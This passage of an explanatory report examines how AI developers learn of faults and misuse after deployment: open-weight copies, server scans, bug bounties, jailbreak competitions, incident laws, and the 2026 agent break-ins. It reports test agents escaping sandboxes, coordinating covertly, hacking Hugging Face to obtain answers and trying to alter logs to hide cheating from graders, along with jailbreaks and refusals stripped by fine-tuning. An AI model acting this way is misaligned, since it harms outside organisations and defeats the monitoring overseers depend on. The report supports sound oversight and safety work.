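At that rate, Airbnb's assistant handles about 1.3 million interactions in 17 days, roughly the number of conversations OpenAI used to test its Deployment Simulation. Alibaba could probably learn a great deal about Qwen's faults from these conversations, but Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so Alibaba had no contract under which to ask for them. Airbnb can check the conversations itself, and it knows whether a guest really got a refund, but what it learns may improve only its own version of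 the model.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. It had not paid a Chinese developer either. The committees examined only three companies, which they called "illustrative, not exhaustive", so their findings don't establish how common this is across the economy.

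The committees want companies to keep an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside each product. A developer could use such a list to find out whom to warn about a newly discovered fault, but not to learn what its model had done. The committees' Republican chairmen were arguing against dependence on China, and they worry that a model reflects its developer's priorities wherever it is used. Their point about tracing copies applies equally to American weights such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

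### Why a released copy cannot be recalled

When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone in about 24 hours. If GLM-5.2 had the same fault, Z.ai could publish a corrected version, but each user would have to download and install it. Removing the old version from Hugging Face would not affect existing copies.

A business with a working product may be slow to replace its model even if it wants to. DoorDash said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. An attacker who likes the old model has no reason to update.

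Users can also remove the developer's protections. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes tests in which Zhipu's newest open model at first refused roughly 95% of harmful requests, but only 3 to 6% after modifications costing an estimated $4,400. A company that hosts a model can add a new classifier when attackers get past the old one, but whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to use a classifier at all.

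### Counting servers from outside

Some outsiders have tried to measure the use of open models by looking for them on the internet. The largest such effort described here is *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. The Hacker News (2026) covered it in January.

They searched for Ollama, a free program that runs models on a person's own computer. Ollama normally accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. A scanner can then contact it and get a description of the models and their capabilities.

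Over 293 days, the researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts (computers running Ollama) in 130 countries. A little over 30% of the hosts were in China. The network was smaller than the total at any one time. The scan averaged about 24,700 observations a day, so it can't have seen more than that many different hosts on an average day. It saw 36% of the hosts only once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of the observations.

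The count also depends on how the scan is done. *Ollama Drama*, an earlier study by Censys, found about 10,600 exposed copies of Ollama. More than a quarter were not using the program's usual port, the numbered channel on which it listens for requests, so a scan of only that port would have missed them. Home internet addresses also change, so a scan that identifies computers by address may count one laptop several times.

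The most common model families in the SentinelLABS study were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, in that order. The average number of models seen on a host rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year. Hosts on home and telecom networks had more models on average, but fewer of these hosts were running a model when scanned. The researchers took this to mean that people were accumulating models over time. People may therefore keep old models on their computers when they add newer ones.

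A developer should be cautious about treating these hosts as typical. Most private installations stay behind a firewall or keep Ollama's safe setting, and companies may use different software altogether. Model size matters as well. The most common models on the exposed hosts had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and most had been compressed to four bits per parameter. At that compression, GLM-5.2 would need

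744 billion × 0.5 bytes = 372 gigabytes

of memory for its weights alone, compared with 4 to 7 gigabytes for the common models. Even if the researchers repeated the scan today, they would probably find few copies of GLM-5.2, including the important ones.

The scan did not collect conversations, so it gives little information about behaviour. About 48% of hosts advertised that their models could make tool calls, but this doesn't show what anyone used that ability for. At least 201 hosts, or about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. A novelist might use those instructions as well as a criminal, and the scan can't distinguish between them. The count also covers only instructions that hosts revealed, and would miss any model whose owner had trained the refusals out of it.

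SentinelLABS also warns that strangers can use these computers for free. If someone sends spam requests to an exposed machine, its owner pays for the electricity and may have the only record of the requests. Between 16% and 19% of the data, depending on the classification method, had no label for the type of network, which makes it harder to find someone to warn.

### Attackers who leave the monitored services

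On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are software that lets AI agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

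If an attacker buys access to Claude through an illegal reseller, the requests still reach a service that Anthropic or a cloud company monitors, although under somebody else's account. Z.ai gets nothing when an attacker runs a downloaded copy of its open model GLM-5.2. The NCSC's statement groups illegal resellers and open models together and gives no numbers for either, so it doesn't show how many attackers have moved to open models.

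Victims of an attack often can't tell what kind of model was used either. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack, but when it disclosed the attack, it still did not know whether the agents had used a hosted model or an open one. They turned out to be OpenAI's agents, taking part in a test.

A series of breaches hit South Korean banks in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek may have logged most of the attack if the tool used the company's own service, but it would have no records to search if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

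Better monitoring can drive attackers to downloaded models without reducing the number of attacks. Suppose 100 groups use a hosted model for attacks, and its developer catches and bans 60% of them a year. If half the groups then switch to downloaded models, the developer bans 30 the next year, down from 60. Misuse would appear to have halved in the developer's published figures, even though all 100 groups are still attacking people.

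Monitoring is still useful, because attackers who leave to avoid it may have to accept a weaker model. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which the open model Kimi 2.5 performed competitively on structured hacking tasks but was worse than the best American models at discovering and exploiting weaknesses. Keeping attackers off the strongest models gives defenders some time to fix their systems.

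*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July, researchers were saying open models were approaching the hacking abilities of those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The House report adds that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open model about as good at building complete attacks as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

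The NCSC says the frameworks make so many attempts that a defender can easily notice them, and that they exploit familiar weaknesses. An organisation that monitors its own network can therefore catch an attack whatever model is behind it. But the agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

### The case for running a model yourself

Hugging Face's choice of model for investigating the July break-in shows why people want open weights. To work out what the attacking agents had done, its security team had to give a model large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

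The team switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, identify stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Running it locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

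Hugging Face has an interest in open models because its business is sharing them, but its requests really were blocked. It also wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it sent feedback to the providers, who therefore learned about a harmful false alarm. Z.ai learned from the same public post that GLM-5.2 had done well. If the model had misread part of the attack and nobody had noticed, Z.ai would not have found out.

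Many users lack the hardware to do this. In the comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a small company without powerful computers could do the same. Another replied that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop machines, would be enough for GLM-5.2. That is much cheaper than a data centre, but still a lot for the maker of the bookkeeper's accounting program to keep ready for an emergency.

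Another advantage of downloaded weights is independence from the vendor. Although Z.ai can't repair a copy of GLM-5.2 that a company runs on its own machines, it can't damage or quietly change that copy either. A company running one could have carried on as usual when US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June 2026. It also would have avoided the server bugs that made Claude worse in 2025.

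Anyone can also inspect open weights. A researcher can run millions of tests without asking the developer's permission, or examine the numbers inside the model. Outsiders have found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics, according to the House report. Ordinary users would be unlikely to notice or complain about such misbehaviour. Still, outsiders' tests have the same limits as a developer's own tests before release.

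Keeping users' data private is a separate problem from trusting the model's behaviour. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* describes lawmakers' concern about sharing large amounts of data with Chinese AI companies. Running Qwen on American computers addresses most of that concern, but the model would be just as likely to write insecure code.

### Claude inside the Pentagon

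Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, but it has supplied Claude for the US military's classified networks. What Anthropic can do on those networks became a central question in court in 2026. Anthropic and the government had disagreed over whether the military could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. In February and March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. It also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

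The government argued that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by altering Claude or switching it off. Anthropic answered with a declaration from Ramasamy, who set up its team for national security customers. According to AIChief's summary, Ramasamy said that a contractor runs Claude on an "air-gapped" system, one with no connection to outside networks, and that Anthropic loses all access once Claude is there. Ramasamy also said that Anthropic has no hidden way in and can't push an unauthorised update.

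Anthropic told a federal appeals court much the same in April. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that it has no visibility into its technology after deployment and no "kill switch". Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports a narrower claim, that Anthropic can't manipulate Claude on classified military networks.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to tell the court that it was powerless, but its account fits the way an isolated network works, and the Pentagon and its contractor could have contradicted it. If the account is right, Anthropic can't receive flags from its classifiers on the network, link suspicious requests, or include any of the conversations in a Clio study. The contractor may keep detailed logs, but Anthropic can't open them.

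Anthropic could therefore learn of a forbidden use only if someone such as an official, the contractor or a journalist told it. The 2026 dispute was about what the contract should permit, so Anthropic could object to autonomous weapons without knowing whether anyone had yet connected Claude to one.

The same isolation makes misbehaviour hard to correct. Suppose Claude regularly leaves out warnings that a source is unreliable when it summarises intelligence reports. An analyst might notice after a month but couldn't send Anthropic the examples, because they are secret. The analyst could perhaps tell Anthropic that "summaries omit caveats", and its engineers would have to reproduce the problem with made-up documents. They could then supply a corrected model, which the government would have to approve and install.

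### Influence before the model arrives

Anthropic's lack of access after deployment doesn't settle the government's complaint, because Anthropic decides how to train Claude before handing it over. A company could in principle train each new version of a model to refuse certain military tasks or do them badly.

Anthropic points out that the Pentagon can test a model before deploying it. Testing would reveal open refusals at once, but it could easily miss a hidden behaviour. If a model misbehaved only when given one phrase out of a million possible ones, a tester who tried 10,000 of those phrases at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. The Pentagon would have the same problem with a model from any other company.

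At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges seemed to accept that distrust of a supplier could justify the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Gregory Katsas, saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Unpredictability alone would count against every large language model, so the case against Anthropic in particular has to rest on the idea that its disagreement with the military makes deliberate interference more likely.

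The courts have disagreed about the government's actions. The California court called the government's record "slim" and ruled for Anthropic. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority had accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

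The Pentagon had meanwhile begun removing Claude from its classified networks, and allowed six months to finish. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. According to Anthropic, only the Pentagon could decide when to remove the model.

### A known customer and unknown users

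Z.ai and Anthropic both lack the conversations in these cases, but Anthropic knows who has its model and can negotiate with them.

| | Downloaded GLM-5.2 | Claude on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Anyone with suitable computers | A contractor, for the Pentagon |
| What binds the user | The MIT licence | A negotiated contract |
| Who could hold a record of use | Whoever runs it | The Pentagon and its contractor |
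| How a correction arrives | The user chooses to download it | The government approves and installs it |
| What the developer can withhold | Later versions, but from everybody | Later versions, from this customer |

A contract could give Anthropic some of the missing information. The Pentagon might agree to send a monthly count of failures by type, or let Anthropic employees with security clearances read the worst examples on the classified network. The government could accept both arrangements without giving Anthropic any new power to change or stop the model, but it would have to trust Anthropic with knowledge of where Claude fails, which would also be useful to an enemy.

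Z.ai can't make a bargain like that with people it can't identify. It could add optional error reports to its own software for running GLM-5.2, but a hospital that chose a local model for privacy would probably turn them off, and an attacker certainly would. For a serious fault, Z.ai's best option may be to publish a warning and a corrected model. The warning would reach careful companies first, but attackers would also learn from it which fault to look for in everyone else's copies.

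## Reports from outsiders: bug bounties, researchers and legal duties

Z.ai learns about downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 mainly from outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic can watch much of their own traffic, but they need outside reports too, and both pay for some kinds through bug bounties. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes before criminals exploit them. Bounties for a model's behaviour are newer. When Anthropic began testing one in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

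The company first publishes a scope, which lists the faults it will pay for, and decides whether to let anyone enter or only people it has vetted. A participant who finds a fault has to prove it, usually with steps the company's staff can repeat. The company then judges how serious the fault is, pays, and tries to fix it. It often requires the finder to keep everything secret.

### What OpenAI pays for

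In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not ordinary security holes. Much of it covers agents. For example, OpenAI will pay someone who shows that text planted by an attacker can hijack another person's agent and make it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports about evading account bans, exposing OpenAI's proprietary information, and other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material.

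OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. It pays up to $7,500 for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems, and the report must recommend a fix, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI makes the final decision on the amount.

OpenAI handles reports of biological jailbreaks privately. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered vetted applicants $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five test questions. A confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, response and finding. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the top reward to $50,000.

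### Two findings from 100,000 attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports results from a bounty run with the security company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to get a model to carry out hacking tasks that its safeguards should block. Anyone could attack Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had given almost the same safeguards as Fable 5, while a smaller, vetted group attacked Fable 5.

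By June 5, 2026, the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work. Two succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks, and neither method worked across tasks. The private competition received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. The system card does not give the number of participants or the payments. An earlier public challenge, in February 2025, drew 339 participants and paid four teams a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

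If Anthropic's estimate of the hours is right, the average attempt took 36 seconds. Most were probably quick variations on an idea, so the competition is better evidence about casual attackers than about patient ones. A real attacker might also automate attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, which participants couldn't do.

Specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got further than the bounty participants. Within a few hours, they got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. A developer relying only on the bounty results would have been too confident.

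Strong safeguards also make a bounty less attractive. Suppose a participant needs 500 hours for a 10% chance of winning $45,000. The expected pay is $9 an hour, and the participant will probably earn nothing. The private competition proved so difficult that Anthropic decided to continue it with hourly pay, partly to keep people interested.

Anthropic also runs a continuing bounty for biological jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part since May 2025. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get answers to eight set questions. The top reward is $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on all eight questions, and narrower jailbreaks earn less. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (May 2025) listed a top reward of $25,000.

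Participants use a special access point where Anthropic can watch their attempts and train on them, so it learns from failed attempts too. This matters because Anthropic had given less priority to searching ordinary traffic for biological jailbreaks after finding that the results gave it too little to act on. By February it had fixed all but the latest jailbreak that outsiders had found, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

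### Faults that nobody listed

A short list of questions makes success easy to judge. In an early test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people tried to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions, and only detailed answers to all ten counted as a universal jailbreak. But people paid to get those answers have little reason to report other problems, such as the model flattering users or deleting their files.

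OpenAI's public bounty might cover the bookkeeper's overwritten invoices as a harmful action by an agent, but the fault would be hard to prove. If it occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a participant who runs 200 tasks a day would need 50 days on average to see it once, and would then have to reproduce it. Because the reward is at most $7,500, most people would look for a different problem to report.

Social harms can be even harder to report. Someone who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot's praise may be harmed over several months without any single answer breaking a rule. OpenAI will consider faults outside its list case by case, but it wants them to have a direct path to harm and a specific fix. The GPT-4o sycophancy of April 2025 would have fit these criteria poorly, since OpenAI responded by withdrawing the whole update.

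Anthropic's security bounty excludes harmful content and hallucinations, which people can report by email instead. But someone who isn't paid has less reason to spend a week working out how to reproduce the fault.

### From Amazon's report to a new classifier

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that took the model off the market on June 12, three days after its release.

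Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models. All eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had unlocked only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

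The repair therefore took less than three weeks, but Anthropic could not sell its best models until it had satisfied the government, so this is weak evidence of how a developer would treat an ordinary researcher's email. Anthropic does not mention any payment to the researchers or say whether Amazon had told it about the problem before the government found out.

The case also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates jailbreaks related to hacking from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores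 0 regardless of the other factors.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's attack demonstration would add nothing because weaker models could produce it too. The government had treated the same report as grounds for restricting two models. A shared scale might prevent some disagreements like this, but only if outsiders trust whoever does the scoring, and developers have an obvious interest in low scores.

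Some reports are wrong. According to Kovacs, a researcher shared apparent evidence that Fable 5's safeguards had failed, but Anthropic found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information. Anthropic sends blocked Fable requests to an older model, which could explain why some outputs were wrongly attributed to Fable 5.

An unpaid tip can also reveal something that a developer's monitoring has missed. In April 2026, an outsider alerted Anthropic to a problem on the platforms where contractors rate its models. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was running without the classifiers that block biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access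 had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### One report for several developers

Software security has had routines for this kind of reporting for decades. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposed adapting them to general-purpose AI. It recommended that researchers use a standard report that identifies the system and explains the flaw, its effects and how to reproduce it. Such a report might have cleared up which model produced the disputed Fable 5 outputs.

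They also wanted developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Testing a model's safeguards often means breaking its terms of use, so a researcher working in good faith risks losing their account or being sued. Finally, they proposed a centre that would pass each report to every developer it might concern, because a method that works on one company's model often works on others.

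Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's public bounty accepts safety problems that a security bounty would reject, and Anthropic's draft scale could become part of a standard report. Researchers' legal protection still depends on the company's judgement. In its security bounty, for instance, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether someone is acting in good faith.

Developers have been slow to share information with each other. According to Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped found, announced in 2026 that it would extend its information sharing beyond its members. But the confidentiality terms of the private bounties restrict sharing. If a participant in OpenAI's biology programme finds a prompt that also defeats Claude's safeguards, the agreement appears to prevent them from telling Anthropic.

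Keeping such a prompt secret is reasonable, because publishing it could help somebody make a weapon. A trusted centre could pass it to other developers without publishing it. Without one, Anthropic learns of a prompt known to OpenAI only if OpenAI shares it or somebody discovers it again.

### Three laws that require reports

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the authorities.

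Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required these developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. It gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harms.

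California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both concern "critical safety incidents". In California, these include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
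|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
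| When the clock starts | When the developer learns of its model's involvement | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Must a customer or victim tell the model's developer? | No, with a partial exception for high-risk systems | No | No |

The European exception concerns AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. An organisation that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system's provider. But if a software company built the system on Claude, that company is normally the provider, so the report could fail to reach Anthropic, which trained the model. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

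California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law doesn't require the state to pass these reports to the developer.

Many events that a developer would want to know about fall outside these laws. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the shooting in Tumbler Ridge would probably not have counted. None of the three laws would require anyone to report the bookkeeper's invoices.

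### The clock starts at discovery

A deadline that runs from discovery cannot make a developer discover anything. If d is the number of days before the developer notices an incident and r is the number it then has to report it, the authorities may wait

d + r days

The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after noticing it, while California normally gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline is a large improvement when the developer notices the incident immediately. If noticing takes 90 days, the total wait falls only from 105 days to 93, and if the developer never notices, neither deadline has any effect.

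In 2026, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, and the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Even if the incident was legally reportable, a deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until Anthropic found it.

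A developer can also stop monitoring its own systems by mistake. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms its contractors used. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers.

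Anthropic still had the transcripts, and after finding the gap it used a Claude model to search them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from people Anthropic had asked to attack the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If there had been any, Anthropic could not have reported it during those eleven months, because it didn't know the classifiers were off. It would have had no transcripts to search if the use had come from a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer or a downloaded model.

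A duty to report may also give a company a reason to search less thoroughly, since it may find something it must disclose. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by asking signatories to look for incidents in outside sources, including news and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It also asks them to make it easier for customers, users and others to report incidents. This could bring in some of the missing reports from hospitals and software makers, but those organisations still don't have to report anything.

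### What incident databases add

Public databases collect cases in which AI has caused harm or nearly done so. The best known, the AI Incident Database, lets anyone submit a case. Its editors check submissions and link them to published reports, mostly news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles.

The monitor's entry on Claude's break-ins, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, shows the limits of this method. AI generated both the summary and the explanation of why the event counted as an incident. The entry correctly describes unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, but it lists the AI's task as "event/anomaly detection", which is closer to a defender's work. A researcher who relied on that label to count break-ins by AI agents would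 miss this case.

Anthropic could not have learned of the break-ins from the entry either. The entry describes changes Anthropic made after the break-ins, so the company already knew about them when the articles appeared. The entry is more useful to other developers, who can check whether their own tests have the same fault, and to researchers looking for patterns across companies.

Because the databases depend heavily on the news, they can't show how common a fault is. Suppose journalists report one in ten incidents that cause a death and one in 100,000 incidents that damage an office's files. If a database had 50 entries of each kind, the two problems would look equally common, even though there had been 500 fatal incidents and five million that damaged files.

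There is little public evidence that developers change their models because of entries in incident databases. Anthropic does not list these databases among its channels for outside reports, though its staff may well read them. News summaries, like complaints on social media, are of limited use to a developer trying to fix a fault because they usually lack the prompts, model version and account details an engineer would need to find the original exchange.

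## Records nobody read in time: the break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had the prompts and transcripts for a series of break-ins by their own models in 2026, but did not realise what had happened for weeks or months. The models were taking part in internal security tests, not serving customers. No privacy promise, zero-retention contract or isolated network kept the companies from reading the records. They were late because they did not look at the records, or did not act on what somebody had seen.

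### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI's ExploitGym test measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In July the company ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. It left out the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left notes for one another on an internal software package server, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Agents had begun leaving such notes in May, while OpenAI was training several research models.

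The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left the first note asking others for a file | No sign that anyone noticed |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
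| July 5 | A monitoring alert followed the package server's failure the night before | Responders found that something had taken administrator-level control of the server, and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Security tests resumed | The leaders handling the outage did not know how the agents had been communicating |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
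| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and July 20. OpenAI does not say whether the team that saw the activity in May told anyone.

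The on-call staff got further with the June 27 warning, finding the message board and connecting it with ExploitGym. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff let the test continue. One likely reason is that a hacking test normally produces activity that looks like hacking, so the scanning may have seemed like a sign that the test was working.

Eight days later, the leaders responding to the server failure did not know that their own on-call staff had already found a message board. They treated the failure as a security flaw in the server. Rebuilding the server removed the flaw and, as a side effect, erased the agents' notes. But the models that had exploited the flaw had not changed, and they were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

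After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI checked whether it was a victim. It could have learned from its own records that it was the source. Hugging Face also had part of the evidence, since it had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

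OpenAI published two accounts on August 26 that differ slightly on the early signals. It wrote in the technical report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" instead of "could" in the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Monitors that were running elsewhere

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents, but not on these tests.

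The misbehaviour would have been much easier to recognise than the bookkeeper's overwritten invoices. One agent that refused to join the others wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Some agents tried to alter their own outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic graders. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors see.

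OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. The estimate relies on knowing the outcome, as does OpenAI's later judgement that it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to police.

Even if the estimate is right, an alert on July 9 or 10 would have come almost two weeks after the one on June 27, which people had read and investigated. The later alert would have prevented the break-in only if somebody had then stopped the test.

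### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI made its role public on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest break-in happened in April.

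All six runs used tests supplied by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access. Four runs with Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the fifth, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the public package library's security software removed it. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a company's web application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

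Anthropic says little about how it searched. Software must have done most of the searching, because a person spending one minute on each run would have needed 2,350 hours. Anthropic started searching on a Thursday, halted all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by Friday had identified all three incidents, including a break-in that had gone unnoticed since April.

Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six:

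1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

For an even chance, Anthropic would have had to sample about 11% of the runs.

The search was also possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, as it normally does with customers' API text, the April records would have been gone by the end of May.

Anthropic could not have relied on the organisations that were broken into to report it. It notified all three on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected and announced its own break-in, which gave OpenAI something to compare with its records.

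Anthropic calls its review proactive, and no victim had complained. But the Office of Representative Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers to Congress suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Both descriptions seem fair, since Anthropic searched voluntarily and published what it found, but it searched because another company had announced a similar failure.

### Eleven months without a flag

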